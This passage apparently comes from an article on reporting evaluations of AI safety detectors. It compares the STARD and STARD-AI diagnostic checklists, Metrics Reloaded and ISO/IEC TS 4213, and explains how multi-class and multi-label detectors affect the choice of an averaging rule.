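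The closest template for a checkable report is STARD, a medical checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. It requires a table of test results against the reference standard, confidence intervals, and an account of how researchers handled missing and indeterminate results. It also requires a flow diagram showing how many participants never had the reference test. STARD-AI, published in 2025, extends the checklist to AI-based tests and adds items on data handling and fairness between groups. Most of these requirements apply to safety detectors if "participant" is replaced with "conversation" or "action". But medical studies usually cover one condition at a time, so an evaluator with many categories also needs to report the averaging rule.

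Two other documents help more with choosing measures than with laying out the results. *Metrics Reloaded* (2024), from the same research group as Reinke and colleagues' catalogue of pitfalls, helps users choose metrics based on a description of their task. It was written for image analysis, where true negatives often cannot be counted. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022), a technical specification for testing machine-learning classifiers, covers binary, multi-class and multi-label tasks separately. Safety evaluators need that distinction to choose an averaging rule. A detector that gives a yes or no for each category is multi-label, while one that picks a single label is multi-class.
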